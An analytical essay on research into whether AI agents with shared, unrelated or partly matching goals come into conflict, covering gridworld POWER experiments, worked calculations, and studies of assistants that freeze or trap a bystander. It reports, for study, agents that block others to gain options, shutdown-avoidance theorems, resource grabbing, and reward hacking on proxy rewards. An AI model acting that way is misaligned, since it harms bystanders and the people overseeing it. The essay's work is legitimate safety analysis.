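In both settings, the penalty reduced the task reward by about 10%, roughly the difference between making nine soups and making eight. It cut adversarial power by about 60% in the kitchen and removed nearly all of it in the laboratory. An alternative method left the reward unchanged but occasionally replaced the partner's move with a harmful one during training. It did almost as well in the kitchen but failed in the laboratory. Li and Dennis had expected trouble there, because harmful moves with a probability of 0.0001 are too rare to learn from reliably.

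If both cooks count every mistake as a loss to the team, whoever makes it, they have a single objective and will agree on whether the ninth soup is worth the risk. But Li and Dennis's penalty counts only the damage that an agent's partner could do. Suppose one job lets whoever holds it destroy an amount L of the shared reward, and the task reward is U whoever has the job. An agent scores U if it holds the job itself and U − λL if its partner does. Each agent would therefore rather have the dangerous job, even though both receive the same task reward.

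This is a small version of the struggle that Harris's reader imagined. It arises because each of Li and Dennis's agents trusts itself more than its partner, and so has a reason to limit its partner's options. In the gridworld, H instead gained POWER when A had more options, because A there never fails and never changes its goal.

### Several good plans

Reliable partners who know the same facts can still get in each other's way if there is more than one good plan. For example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and share a reward of 1 if they pass safely.

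| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Two drivers approaching each other pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents from separate training runs can learn incompatible conventions in the same way. Each run ends with a perfect score, so no one can tell from the scores that a mixed pair will get 0.

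*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a test of this kind with two language models, both based on GPT-3.5. One had learned from examples to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and the other to move left, following an Indian convention. Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The failures are unsurprising because the experimenters built in the incompatibility, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. But neither model could have avoided the failures just by following its own convention more skilfully.

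Strangers who can't agree on a plan beforehand may have to accept less than the highest payoff. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), two players each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Several identical-looking levers pay 1, and a single distinctive lever pays 0.9. Strangers do best by pulling the distinctive lever, because picking at random among the others would average 0.5 if there were two of them and less if there were more.

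A team can also get stuck on a worse plan. In a game with a shared reward, the best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one player could gain by changing strategy alone, everyone would gain, and the plan wouldn't have been the best. Garrido-Merchán proves this and shows that a Nash equilibrium isn't always the best joint plan. Suppose Ann and Ben pool their earnings. Ann can mow a lawn for 6, or turn up to move a piano, which pays 10 if Ben comes too and nothing if he doesn't. Ann mowing while Ben stays at home is an equilibrium because neither can raise the total by switching alone, but they earn 4 less than they would by moving the piano together.

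Harris and Suo's procedure would lead Ann and Ben to this failure. If Ann is H, she plans as if Ben will turn up half the time, so she expects 5 from the piano and chooses the lawn. Ben then adapts perfectly to her plan but cannot improve it, so they miss the best outcome even though they agree on the value of every outcome.

Agents with identical goals should be able to solve most of these problems by communicating, since one can announce a plan and the others can follow it without anyone having a reason to lie, but they also need to know what to discuss. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a pair a different feature to add to the same software. The features were compatible, and a pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both. The agents could message each other at any time. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about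 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Messages reduced clashes between the agents' edits but didn't raise the success rate. This isn't a pure case of identical goals, because each agent saw only its own assignment. Both models also date from 2025, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that failures of this kind will become rarer as AI systems get more capable, whereas conflicts between agents with different goals could get worse.

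The guarantee therefore covers only two agents who have the same reward function over joint states and the same discount factor, when we assess their prospects with the same information and for the same pair of policies. Every joint state then has exactly the same value for both. If their goals are only nearly identical, the proof doesn't apply, though they may still agree about most states. Even when it applies, it doesn't ensure that the agents will find a good plan or have grounds to trust each other.

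## Why do agents with unrelated goals come into conflict?

Harris and Suo repeated the 3x3 experiment with independent reward functions (β = 0). This time the POWER correlation α was about −0.5, so situations that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

H still had more POWER in the centre than in a corner. When the agents shared a goal, H had benefited from A's freedom of movement, but now it had less POWER the better placed A was. Of the three joint states Harris and Suo compare, H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner, less when both were in the centre, and least when H was in a corner.

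A also had the most POWER in the centre and the least in a corner, but H's position had almost no effect on A's POWER. Harris and Suo attribute this to A's ability to exploit H's frozen policy almost perfectly. They found the same pattern in many of their experiments, but not all.

They found that, overall, agents with independent terminal goals (β = 0) had opposed instrumental values (α below 0), and named this result *instrumental misalignment by default*. It also held on a larger maze. Harris calls the findings direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, but adds that they hold "at least, in the settings we looked at". How far they extend beyond those settings depends on what causes the misalignment.

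Crowding can't cause the conflict here. The agents can share a cell, so neither can block the other, and there is nothing for them to use up.

### Two agents, one outcome

Harris and Suo explain the conflict in a footnote to the third article in the series. Because a separate reward is drawn for every joint state, whenever A moves, H faces a completely new set of rewards for the cells it could go to next, and whenever H moves, the same happens to A.

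Two flatmates are furnishing a shared living room, and each cares how the sofa and curtains look together. She chooses the sofa, then he chooses the curtains. If the shop sells only one kind of curtain, she can pick the sofa that goes best with it. If it sells twenty kinds and she has no idea what he likes, she can't tell which sofa will go with the curtains he picks. The larger selection helps him and hurts her, even though their tastes are unrelated rather than opposed.

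Kauffman and Johnsen (1991) modelled a similar structure in biology, in which species evolve together, each on its own *fitness landscape*. The landscape assigns every possible set of genes a number for how well an organism with those genes does. Each species evolves towards higher fitness, but its fitness also depends on the genes of the species around it, so when one species adapts, the landscapes of the others change. A parameter C sets how many of a partner's genes affect the fitness contribution of each of a species' own genes. If C is 0, each species evolves independently.

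### A single move, worked out

A small game, not one of Harris and Suo's experiments, illustrates the effect numerically. H chooses one of two rows in a table, and then A chooses one of n columns. Each cell holds a reward for H and a reward for A, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As in the gridworld, H plans as if A will choose at random, so it picks the row with the highest average reward for itself. A knows which row H has chosen and picks the column that gives A the highest reward in that row.

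With one column, A has no choice. H picks the row with the better of two uniform draws, which averages 2/3. If the goals are independent, A gets whatever is in that row, which averages 1/2.

With two columns, H has to compare two row averages. An average of two draws is usually closer to 1/2 than a single draw is, so the better of the two averages tends to be less good than the better of two single draws. The probability that a row's average is at most x is

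F(x) = 2x² for x up to 1/2, and F(x) = 1 − 2(1 − x)² for x above 1/2.

The better average is at most x only if both averages are, which has probability F(x)². Its expected value is therefore

∫₀¹ [1 − F(x)²] dx = 1 − (1/40 + 43/120) = 37/60 ≈ 0.617,

where 1/40 is the integral of F(x)² from 0 to 1/2 and 43/120 is the integral from 1/2 to 1.

If the goals are independent, A's choice of column doesn't depend on H's rewards. H is equally likely to get the better or the worse cell in its row, so it expects the row's average, 37/60. A takes the better of two draws and expects 2/3.

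If the goals are identical, A always picks the cell that is better for both. The better of two cells is on average 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 above the average of its row. Choosing the row with the higher average doesn't change the expected size of this gap, because the expected gap is the same for a row with average x as for a row with average 1 − x. Both agents therefore expect 37/60 + 1/6 = 47/60.

| Goals | Columns A can choose from | H's expected reward | A's expected reward |
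|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| Independent | 2 | 37/60 ≈ 0.617 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Identical | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Identical | 2 | 47/60 ≈ 0.783 | 47/60 ≈ 0.783 |

With independent goals, the extra column raises A's expected reward by a third and lowers H's by 7.5%, even though A isn't working against H. In half of all cases, A's favourite cell in the row is also the better one for H. A's choice of column is effectively random with respect to H's goal, so H's own choice has less effect on its reward. H would lose exactly as much if A tossed a coin to choose the column.

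### From one move to the grid

Very short-sighted agents on the 3x3 grid play this game at every step. The three, four or five cells H can reach in one step are the rows of the table, and the cells A can reach are the columns. H's POWER is therefore the expected value of the best row average, while A's POWER is the same as a lone agent's. Calculating both for every combination of positions gives the following values.

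| | A in a corner | A at the middle of an edge | A in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's POWER, H in a corner | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| H's POWER, H at the middle of an edge | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.633 |
| H's POWER, H in the centre | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.650 |
| A's POWER, wherever H is | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |

H's values fall from left to right and A's rise. H does best in the centre with A in a corner, somewhat worse with both in the centre, and worst when H is in a corner. Harris and Suo found the same order. H's position makes no difference to A, because A knows which row H will pick and isn't affected by how many other rows H could have picked. Over all 81 joint states, these values give α ≈ −0.61, not far from the −0.5 in the experiment.

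So caring about the same joint state can produce opposed values without blocking, scarcity or long-term planning. The calculation doesn't cover patient agents, who have to consider how each move affects the next.

The table also shows that, in this limit, A's position affects H's POWER nearly as much as H's own position does. When H is in the centre, A's move from a corner to the centre reduces H's POWER by about 6%, from 0.695 to 0.650. With A in a corner, H's own move from the centre to a corner would reduce it by about 8%.

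### What if H knew what A wanted?

H's loss also depends on how H plans. If H could see A's rewards as well as its own in the single-move game, it could predict which column A would choose in each row. H would then take the better of the two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average however many columns A has. A would still get its best cell in whichever row H chose. In the short-sighted version of the grid, H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's position, so α would be 0.

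In this simple case, the agents' values conflict only if both agents care about the same outcome and H cannot foresee what A will do. The flatmate with the sofa, for example, could avoid much of her problem by asking about curtains first. Harris and Suo build in the second condition by having H plan for an A that moves at random. That may be a fair picture of people who have never met a powerful AI, but it is less convincing for people who have lived with one for years and can observe what it tends to do.

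It is unclear how far this carries over to longer games, where a patient H has to foresee a whole sequence of moves by A, and A responds to H's policy. Still, the single-move result is a reason to doubt that unrelated goals alone are enough to make two agents' values conflict.

### If each agent cares only about its own position

The other condition is easier to remove completely. Suppose each agent's reward depends only on the cell it is in, and the agents can still pass through each other. Neither agent's moves then affect the other's rewards or where the other can go, so each faces the same problem as it would alone on the grid.

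If P(x) is the POWER of a lone agent in cell x, then for every joint state in which H is in cell h and A is in cell a,

POWER_H(h, a) = P(h) and POWER_A(h, a) = P(a).

Each of H's nine cells is paired once with each of A's nine cells, so the average of P(h) × P(a) over all 81 joint states equals the average of P(h) times the average of P(a). The covariance is therefore 0, and so is α. In the single-move game, this corresponds to giving H the same reward in every column of a row. Adding a second column for A then leaves H's expected reward at 2/3.

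This result is a derivation, not a published experiment, but anyone could check it by changing how Gladstone AI's POWERplay code draws rewards. It holds at any discount factor, however far ahead the agents plan. The agents are now like flatmates who each decorate their own bedroom instead of furnishing a shared living room, so their choices don't affect one another. This corresponds to setting C to 0 in the model of evolving species.

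Both agents would still have the most POWER in the centre of the grid. Their instrumental goals would thus converge as Bostrom described, since being in the centre is useful for almost any goal about where to stand. But the agents would not conflict, because one could be in the centre without making the other worse off. They could even share a favourite cell and meet there.

### Separate goals, shared means

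Agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict when they draw on the same limited resource. For example, two flatmates may not care what each other's bedroom looks like, but if they buy their furniture from a shared bank account, whatever one spends leaves less for the other.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled this kind of case. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent's utility be the sum of what it gets from each. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gets the same utility from that region whatever happens there. It may still have a reason to act there, because it can collect resources in one region and spend them in another. This weighs against some writers' argument that a powerful AI would leave people alone if it had no interest in the part of the universe where they live.

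Suppose the agent has a plan that leaves such a region alone, but it could take some action there that yields at least as many resources as it uses. For example, solar panels eventually produce more energy than it takes to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent can add such an action to its plan without doing any worse, as long as the rest of the plan can spare the resources the action uses. If the extra resources let the agent achieve something better elsewhere, it does strictly better by taking them. It will trade with others, but only while trade brings in more than taking resources by force.

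Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that these proofs are simple, and only one agent makes choices in their model. A region's inhabitants can bargain, hide their resources or fight back only through the region's fixed rules. The result therefore concerns what the agent has reason to do, and it doesn't settle how a dispute between two capable agents would end. But it does mean that harmony in the own-position variant depends both on the agents having separate goals and on each agent's options being independent of what the other does.

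Agents can reduce each other's options without using up resources. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed three agents in 5x5 gridworlds with walls and movable boxes: a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander each score a point for reaching their own goal cell, which then moves. Neither one's score depends on where the other is, but a badly placed box can trap either of them.

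Yang and colleagues measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the world three steps later, a quantity known as *empowerment*. In 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trained for, the bystander had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

The assistants at both extremes had the same abilities. They could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96% for assistants trained to infer the user's goal and help reach it, and 27% for assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistants already assumed that the bystander would move at random when they estimated the user's prospects, so they had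 less reason to interfere.

If that explanation is right, the conflict in the 3x3 grid is related to a more recognisable kind. In the single-move game, A's freedom leaves H worse off because H can't predict A, but H can do nothing about it. An agent in H's position that could freeze A would have a reason to do so, even if it bore A no ill will.

The percentages need careful interpretation because they compare the trained assistant with one that moves boxes at random. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner at the start. A random assistant will sometimes move the box by accident, while the trained assistant learns to leave it there, since freeing the bystander does nothing for the user. The percentages therefore combine cases where the assistant got in the bystander's way with cases where it merely failed to help. The grids are also small, and the bystanders never adapt to what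 the assistant does.

### When are real goals like this?

Harris and Suo's claim that agents' values are opposed "by default" therefore applies only when the agents share a state that both care about. Real agents can share a state in this sense because they have preferences about the same thing, such as what to build on a piece of land, or because their separate projects draw on the same supply.

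Land, energy and computing power are often like this. If two research groups with unrelated projects share a computer cluster, each group's results depend on how many machines the other is using. A farmer and a town with otherwise unrelated aims may both depend on the same river. Yang and colleagues mention a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to plan their work. The assistant can cause this problem without knowing that the others exist.

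Such cases also differ from the 3x3 grid in that when one group takes half the machines, the other predictably has fewer. On the grid, H's reward averages 0.5 wherever A stands, so no position of A's is bad for H in itself. H suffers only because A might go on to change the situation in ways H didn't plan for. The grid therefore shows that opposed values don't require scarcity, but it can't be used to estimate how severe a conflict over scarce resources would be.

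Many goals hardly interact. Somebody practising the piano in Lisbon is unaffected when a stranger in Osaka moves from the kitchen to the bedroom. In the gridworld, where rewards are drawn independently for every joint state, the stranger's move would completely change the pianist's preferences. These independent draws make the agents' goals extremely entangled, while the own-position variant does not entangle them at all. Most pairs of real agents fall somewhere in between, since most people care about what a few others do and are indifferent to the daily movements of everyone else. A powerful AI's goals might be more entangled with other people's goals than two strangers' goals are with each other, if its projects were large enough to affect the land and energy that everybody uses.

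Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related criticism of how the theorems of Turner and colleagues count states. In these theorems, an agent tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

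If we accept that conclusion, designers could prevent trouble by telling their AI about Dreamland. If we instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can no longer predict much about its behavior from the number of states. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but notes that it also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

A similar challenge applies to the gridworld result, although Thorstad doesn't discuss it. α is about −0.5 if every pair of positions is treated as a separate thing to want, but 0 if an agent can only want particular positions for itself. The map and the available moves are the same in both cases, so the result depends on an assumption about which differences between situations matter to the agents.

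The severity of the conflict also depends on how rewards are distributed. Harris and Suo note that real-world rewards are sparser than their uniform draws and often follow power laws, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. Suppose each reward in the single-move game is 1 with a probability of 1%, and 0 otherwise. A second column then nearly doubles A's expected reward, from 0.0100 to 0.0199, but lowers H's only from 0.0199 to 0.0198. Their interests are still opposed, but H loses very little. Over many moves H could lose a lot more, because it might find one of the rare joint states that give it a reward and need A to stay where it is.

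Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal rather than systematic. They believe instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong and would be glad if they were. The calculations here suggest looking for exceptions in worlds where the agents' rewards depend less on each other's positions, or where H can learn what A wants.

### Opposed overall, or rivals for one thing?

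Harris and Suo distinguish having opposed values overall from competing for a particular item. Suppose two friends are playing Minecraft, a video game about mining materials and building with them. They may both benefit from the structures they build together, so most situations that are good for one are good for the other, and α is positive. They can still compete for a block of gold, because only one of them can mine it.

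In the 3x3 grid, by contrast, the agents' values are opposed on the whole, but there is nothing like the block of gold to compete for, and neither agent can deny the other a cell. Because α is a single correlation across all joint states, its sign doesn't show whether agents are competing for something specific. The remedies also differ. The friends could settle their rivalry by finding more gold or agreeing to take turns, but neither would help H, who needs to know where A is going next.

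## How do foresight and the ability to block others change the conflict?

On the 3x3 grid, the agents could walk through each other, and no cell was far from any other. Harris and Suo then moved H and A to the 7x7 maze used earlier to measure a lone agent's POWER. The agents still had independent goals (β = 0). In some runs they could share a cell, as before. In others, a *no-overlap rule* prevented this, so an agent standing in a corridor blocked the other from passing.

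The maze has 31 open cells. Agents that can share a cell have 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and the no-overlap rule reduces this to 31 × 30 = 930. Harris and Suo published the POWER correlation α for four cases.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the agents were instrumentally misaligned by default. But the no-overlap rule weakened the opposition between short-sighted agents and strengthened it between far-sighted ones.

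Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. That share is 29% for a correlation of −0.54, 20% for −0.45, and 10% for −0.32. Even in the most opposed case, a straight-line relationship with A's POWER leaves most of the variation in H's POWER unexplained.

### Why blocking gave short-sighted agents something in common

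Harris and Suo illustrate the short-sighted case with two joint states. H is in the same cell in both, while A is in the corridor cell next to H in one and at a junction elsewhere in the other.

| Where A is | H's POWER if they can share a cell | H's POWER if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| In the corridor, next to H | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| At a junction elsewhere | 0.653 | 0.651 |

When the agents can share a cell, H is better off with A in the corridor, because A has fewer places to go next and so disrupts H's plans less. The gap of 0.027 is close to the 0.024 from the single-move calculation on the 3x3 grid, where H is at the middle of an edge and A moves from a corner to an edge.

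The no-overlap rule reverses the order. When A is next to H, it now blocks one of H's exits, which lowers H's POWER by 0.040, but the rule makes almost no difference when A is at the junction. A's POWER is also lower when H is next to it. Both agents therefore have low POWER in the same joint states, which raises α.

A little algebra shows why the effect is modest. Suppose being side by side costs H an amount d_H and A an amount d_A, and that this happens in a fraction p of the joint states, regardless of what else makes a state good or bad. It then adds

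p(1 − p) × d_H × d_A

to the covariance of their POWER. Both losses have the same sign, so the addition is positive. But p is small. Connecting 31 cells takes at least 30 openings between neighbours, and each opening accounts for two joint states, one for each way round. That makes at least 60 of the 930 joint states, or about 6%, plus a few more if the maze has loops.

Harris and Suo describe the agents as collaborating to avoid each other, but "collaborating" overstates the result, because α compares how much the agents stand to gain in each state, not what they do. The rule did not help H, whose POWER fell in both example states. The agents' interests became less opposed because both now faced the same nuisance.

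### Why foresight did not make the conflict worse by itself

Far-sighted agents' POWER is concentrated in a few central cells, which suggests that α should become more negative as γ rises. The conjecture by Turner and colleagues about resources suggests the same. But when the agents could share cells, α became less negative, going from −0.54 to −0.32.

The far-sighted agents valued the centre. H had more POWER when it was centrally placed and less when A was. A also gained from a central position, but H's position made little difference to A. But as long as the agents can share a cell, they don't necessarily compete when they want the same places.

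This explains why the opposition need not grow, but not why it shrank, and Harris and Suo don't offer a reason. Perhaps A's current position matters less to a patient H, which cares about the next hundred steps or so, because A will soon move, but H's own position is just as temporary. For α to weaken, the effect of A's position on H has to shrink relative to everything else that affects H, and nobody has worked out whether or why it does.

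Even under the no-overlap rule, the far-sighted agents were no more opposed than the short-sighted ones (α was about −0.45 for both), so neither column of the results supports the simple expectation. Foresight mattered here because it changed how the agents could use their ability to block each other.

### How A gains by shutting H in

The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. Under the no-overlap rule, far-sighted H had relatively low POWER there, particularly in two cells where A could still block H's exit from two steps away from the spot it would need to occupy. A's POWER was highest in those joint states. They form a small cluster at one extreme of Harris and Suo's plot, where A's POWER is very high and H's is low. α fell from −0.32 to −0.45.

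Part of that fall comes from excluding the states in which the agents share a cell. H then has to be somewhere else whenever A is in the best cell, which by itself makes their POWER slightly more opposed. If H's POWER is roughly the sum of one part that depends on its own cell and another that depends on A's, dropping the 31 shared-cell states lowers α by at most about 1/30, or 0.03, compared with the actual fall of 0.13.

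A can benefit from trapping H even when their goals are unrelated, because A's reward depends on where both agents are, and blocking lets A control a part of the joint state that H would otherwise decide. As an invented example, suppose A can settle into any of four lasting arrangements of the two agents, and the reward for each is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. The best of the four gives A an average reward of 4/5. If A can also stand at the mouth of the corridor with H inside, it has a fifth arrangement to choose from, and the average rises to 5/6. When trapped, H has to stay in a place it didn't choose, where its reward averages 1/2.

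In this example, A would use the block for only one in five of its possible goals. Having the option still raises A's POWER, because POWER is an average over all those goals.

Blocking also limits A's own movement, because A has to stand in the corridor's entrance. A reader of the series had asked Harris about a car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, which forces a seller who would accept that much to take it. Harris replied that the maze contained a similar trade, in which an agent gives up some of its own options to restrict the other's. A preferred to keep its options open, but it valued being able to make the trade.

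### A sudden change above γ = 0.9

Harris and Suo noticed that the benefit of being able to block H appeared fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor. Up to about γ = 0.9, A's POWER wasn't visibly higher in positions where A could trap H. Somewhere above that it was, which surprised them.

For any one goal, a threshold is what we should expect. Suppose that getting into position costs A an amount c of reward per step for k steps, and that holding H there then gains it g per step for ever. Blocking pays if

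γᵏ × g > (1 − γᵏ) × c, or equivalently γᵏ > c/(c + g).

If A loses 0.3 per step for four steps by blocking and gains 0.1 per step afterwards, it should block only if γ is above 0.93. But the losses and gains differ between goals, so the thresholds do too, and averaging over goals should smooth out the jump. Either the thresholds in this maze lie close together or the change was more gradual than it looked. Each heat map has its own colour scale, which makes it hard to judge by eye how fast an effect grows. Harris and Suo didn't publish the sweep, so readers can't tell from the articles which explanation is right.

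In other settings, crossing a threshold in foresight can make agents cooperate. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) analyses two learners in a two-state version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Above a critical discount factor, the learners could settle into a pattern where each cooperated in a different state and both earned high rewards. Below it, both always defected. The result depended on how they started, and learners that began by acting uniformly at random never came close to cooperating at any discount factor. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) also reports markedly more cooperation at higher discount factors, among learners whose behaviour affects their reputation.

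These experiments measure cooperation rather than POWER, so they don't contradict the maze results. Both sides also keep learning in these experiments, whereas H never revises its policy in the maze. A far-sighted A in the maze therefore has no need to avoid retaliation or maintain a partnership.

### How much can one maze show?

Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs. Their articles cover a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran, which sampled only a tiny part of the possible set-ups. One maze is enough to show that blocking *can* bring far-sighted agents into sharper conflict, but not how often this happens, especially since they chose which examples to present. They also give the correlations without margins of error, so it is unclear how reliable a difference such as −0.54 against −0.45 is.

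The researchers drew all rewards independently and uniformly, and H always planned as if A moved at random. The no-overlap rule was the simplest physical interaction they could think of. They suggest trying more realistic interactions, looking for other sudden changes at high discount factors, and isolating what makes the misalignment stronger or weaker.

The published runs always combine blocking with rewards that depend on both agents' positions, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes a correlation. A useful further experiment would keep the no-overlap rule but make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell. Such rewards give α = 0 when agents can pass through each other, so any correlation that appeared would come from the agents getting in each other's way.

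Gladstone AI's POWERplay code has been public since October 2022, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a direct extension of the experiments. Rerunning the code would only check the calculations, and testing how general the results are requires other mazes, rewards and starting assumptions.

In the closest later work, Yang and colleagues study assistants that serve one user and disempower a bystander. They use a different measure and don't build on the maze experiments, but they do vary how much the assistant can interfere. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 layouts for each level of ability.

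| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More ability to interfere didn't always mean more harm. For assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment, the figure fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so were less likely to hinder the bystander by accident. Another possible reason is that they no longer had a body on the grid to block anyone's path.

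Some assistants with bodies blocked others much as A did in the corridor. In one layout, an assistant that could push and pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the user headed that way. In another, an assistant that could only push moved onto the bystander's goal cell and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues took these examples from the layouts with the most disempowerment, and the gap-building didn't appear in every training run. Still, the examples show that blocking can emerge in agents that learn by trial and error, as well as in the maze's perfect planners. The experiments don't test the role of foresight, because they all measured empowerment over the same three steps.

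Yang and colleagues also tried training an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared the results in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

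## How closely must goals match before the conflict disappears?

Harris and Suo also tested cases between independent and identical goals. On the 3x3 grid, they drew each pair of reward functions so that H and A got the same one with probability β and independent ones otherwise. As β rose from 0 to 1, the POWER correlation α increased smoothly from about −0.5 to 1, staying negative until β reached about 0.2.

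The probability of a match, β, is also the correlation between the agents' rewards. The covariance equals the variance when the rewards match and is zero when they are drawn independently, so overall it is β times the variance.

A β of 0.2 therefore means that A has a one in five chance of having exactly the same goal as H, and otherwise has an unrelated one. It doesn't mean that A shares a fifth of H's goal. Harris suggested reading β as a person's uncertainty about how well aligned an AI is. If the AI turns out to have an unrelated goal, the person is as badly off as at β = 0.

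### Why POWER follows a straight line

The agents' policies depend on the reward functions they get, but not on the odds of getting them. Changing β changes only how often each kind of pair turns up. For either agent and any joint state,

POWER at β = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) × (POWER with independent goals)

If H's POWER in some state is 0.9 with identical goals and 0.6 with independent ones, it is 0.66 at β = 0.2. This value would change if H took β into account when planning, because its policy would then vary with β.

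The POWER correlation α doesn't follow a straight line. If it did, it would cross zero at β = 1/3, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0. Its sign is the sign of the covariance between the two agents' POWER. Write P for the POWER they share when their goals are identical, and Q_H and Q_A for their POWER when their goals are independent. The covariance across joint states is

β² × Var(P) + β(1 − β) × [Cov(P, Q_H) + Cov(P, Q_A)] + (1 − β)² × Cov(Q_H, Q_A)

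The first term is positive and the last is negative. The value of β at which the total reaches zero depends on how much POWER varies from state to state and on how opposed the agents are at β = 0. We therefore can't work out how closely goals would have to match on the maze from the four correlations that Harris and Suo measured there, which range from −0.54 to −0.32. They didn't publish a sweep for the maze.

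### Other worlds, other thresholds

The single-move game, in which H picks a row and A then picks a column, has a threshold that we can calculate exactly. With one column, H expects 40/60. With two, it expects 37/60 if the goals are independent and 47/60 if they are identical. H stops losing from A's second option when

47/60 × β + 37/60 × (1 − β) = 40/60

which gives β = 0.3. A gains from the second column at any β, so below 0.3 the extra column helps A and hurts H, and above 0.3 it helps both.

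Small changes to the game can change the threshold a lot. Suppose A has an unlimited number of columns. If the goals are independent, H expects 1/2 whichever row it chooses. If the goals are identical, A can always find a cell worth almost 1 to both. The table compares H's expected reward when A has no choice and when A has more columns.

| Version of the game | A has one column | More columns, independent goals | More columns, identical goals | β at which H breaks even |
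|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rows, A gets 2 columns | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.783 | 0.30 |
| 2 rows, A gets unlimited columns | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.33 |
| 9 rows, A gets unlimited columns | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.80 |
| 2 rows, A gets 2 columns, each reward is 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0 | 0.0199 | 0.0198 | 0.0394 | 0.005 |

With nine rows, H can do very well alone and has a lot to lose from an unpredictable partner, so it should welcome a free A only if A is very likely to share its goal. When rewards are rare, H has little to lose, and a good partner doubles its chances. If each agent cares only about its own position and can pass through the other, the agents do not conflict even at β = 0.

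Harris and Suo suggest that the required correlation could be evidence of how hard it is to align AI. They also report, without publishing the data, that agents in their other experiments seemed to need at least somewhat positively correlated goals to avoid interfering with each other. But the threshold ranges from 0.005 to 0.8 across versions of this simple game, so we can infer little about real AI systems unless we know which version they resemble. Harris and Suo also say that the shape of their curve depends strongly on the lottery, which is only one of many ways to produce a given reward correlation.

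### When 94% correlation is worse than none

Suppose A will build a house for H and can choose from 100 designs. H scores them from 1 for the worst to 100 for the best. A gives each design one point less than H does, with one exception.

| Design | H's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| H's least favourite | 1 | 100 |
| H's second least favourite | 2 | 1 |
| H's third least favourite | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … |
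| H's favourite | 100 | 99 |

If pairs of scores are assigned to designs at random, the reward correlation is 1 − 6/101, or about 0.94. Yet A builds the design that H likes least. If A's preferences were unrelated to H's, H would get 50.5 points on average.

Harris and Suo acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they reject correlation as a measure of alignment for any real-world application. Correlation counts all outcomes equally, but a capable agent pursues the few it likes best, and the two agents may disagree most about those.

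The damage depends on how hard A optimises, for example on whether it always takes its favourite design or picks at random from the designs it scores highest.

| A picks at random from | H's average score |
|---|---|
| All 100 designs | 50.5 |
| Its top 50 | 74.5 |
| Its top 10 | 86.5 |
| Its top 2 | 50.5 |
| Its favourite only | 1 |

As A becomes choosier, H gains at first and then loses nearly everything. Anyone who watched A improve from the first row to the third would have good reason to trust it with more freedom.

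Trained agents show a similar pattern. Designers usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they train an agent on a *proxy*, a reward function meant to approximate their true one. An agent is *reward hacking* when it scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that this happened even though the two rewards were significantly positively correlated. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents in the first 1% of training, but still high.

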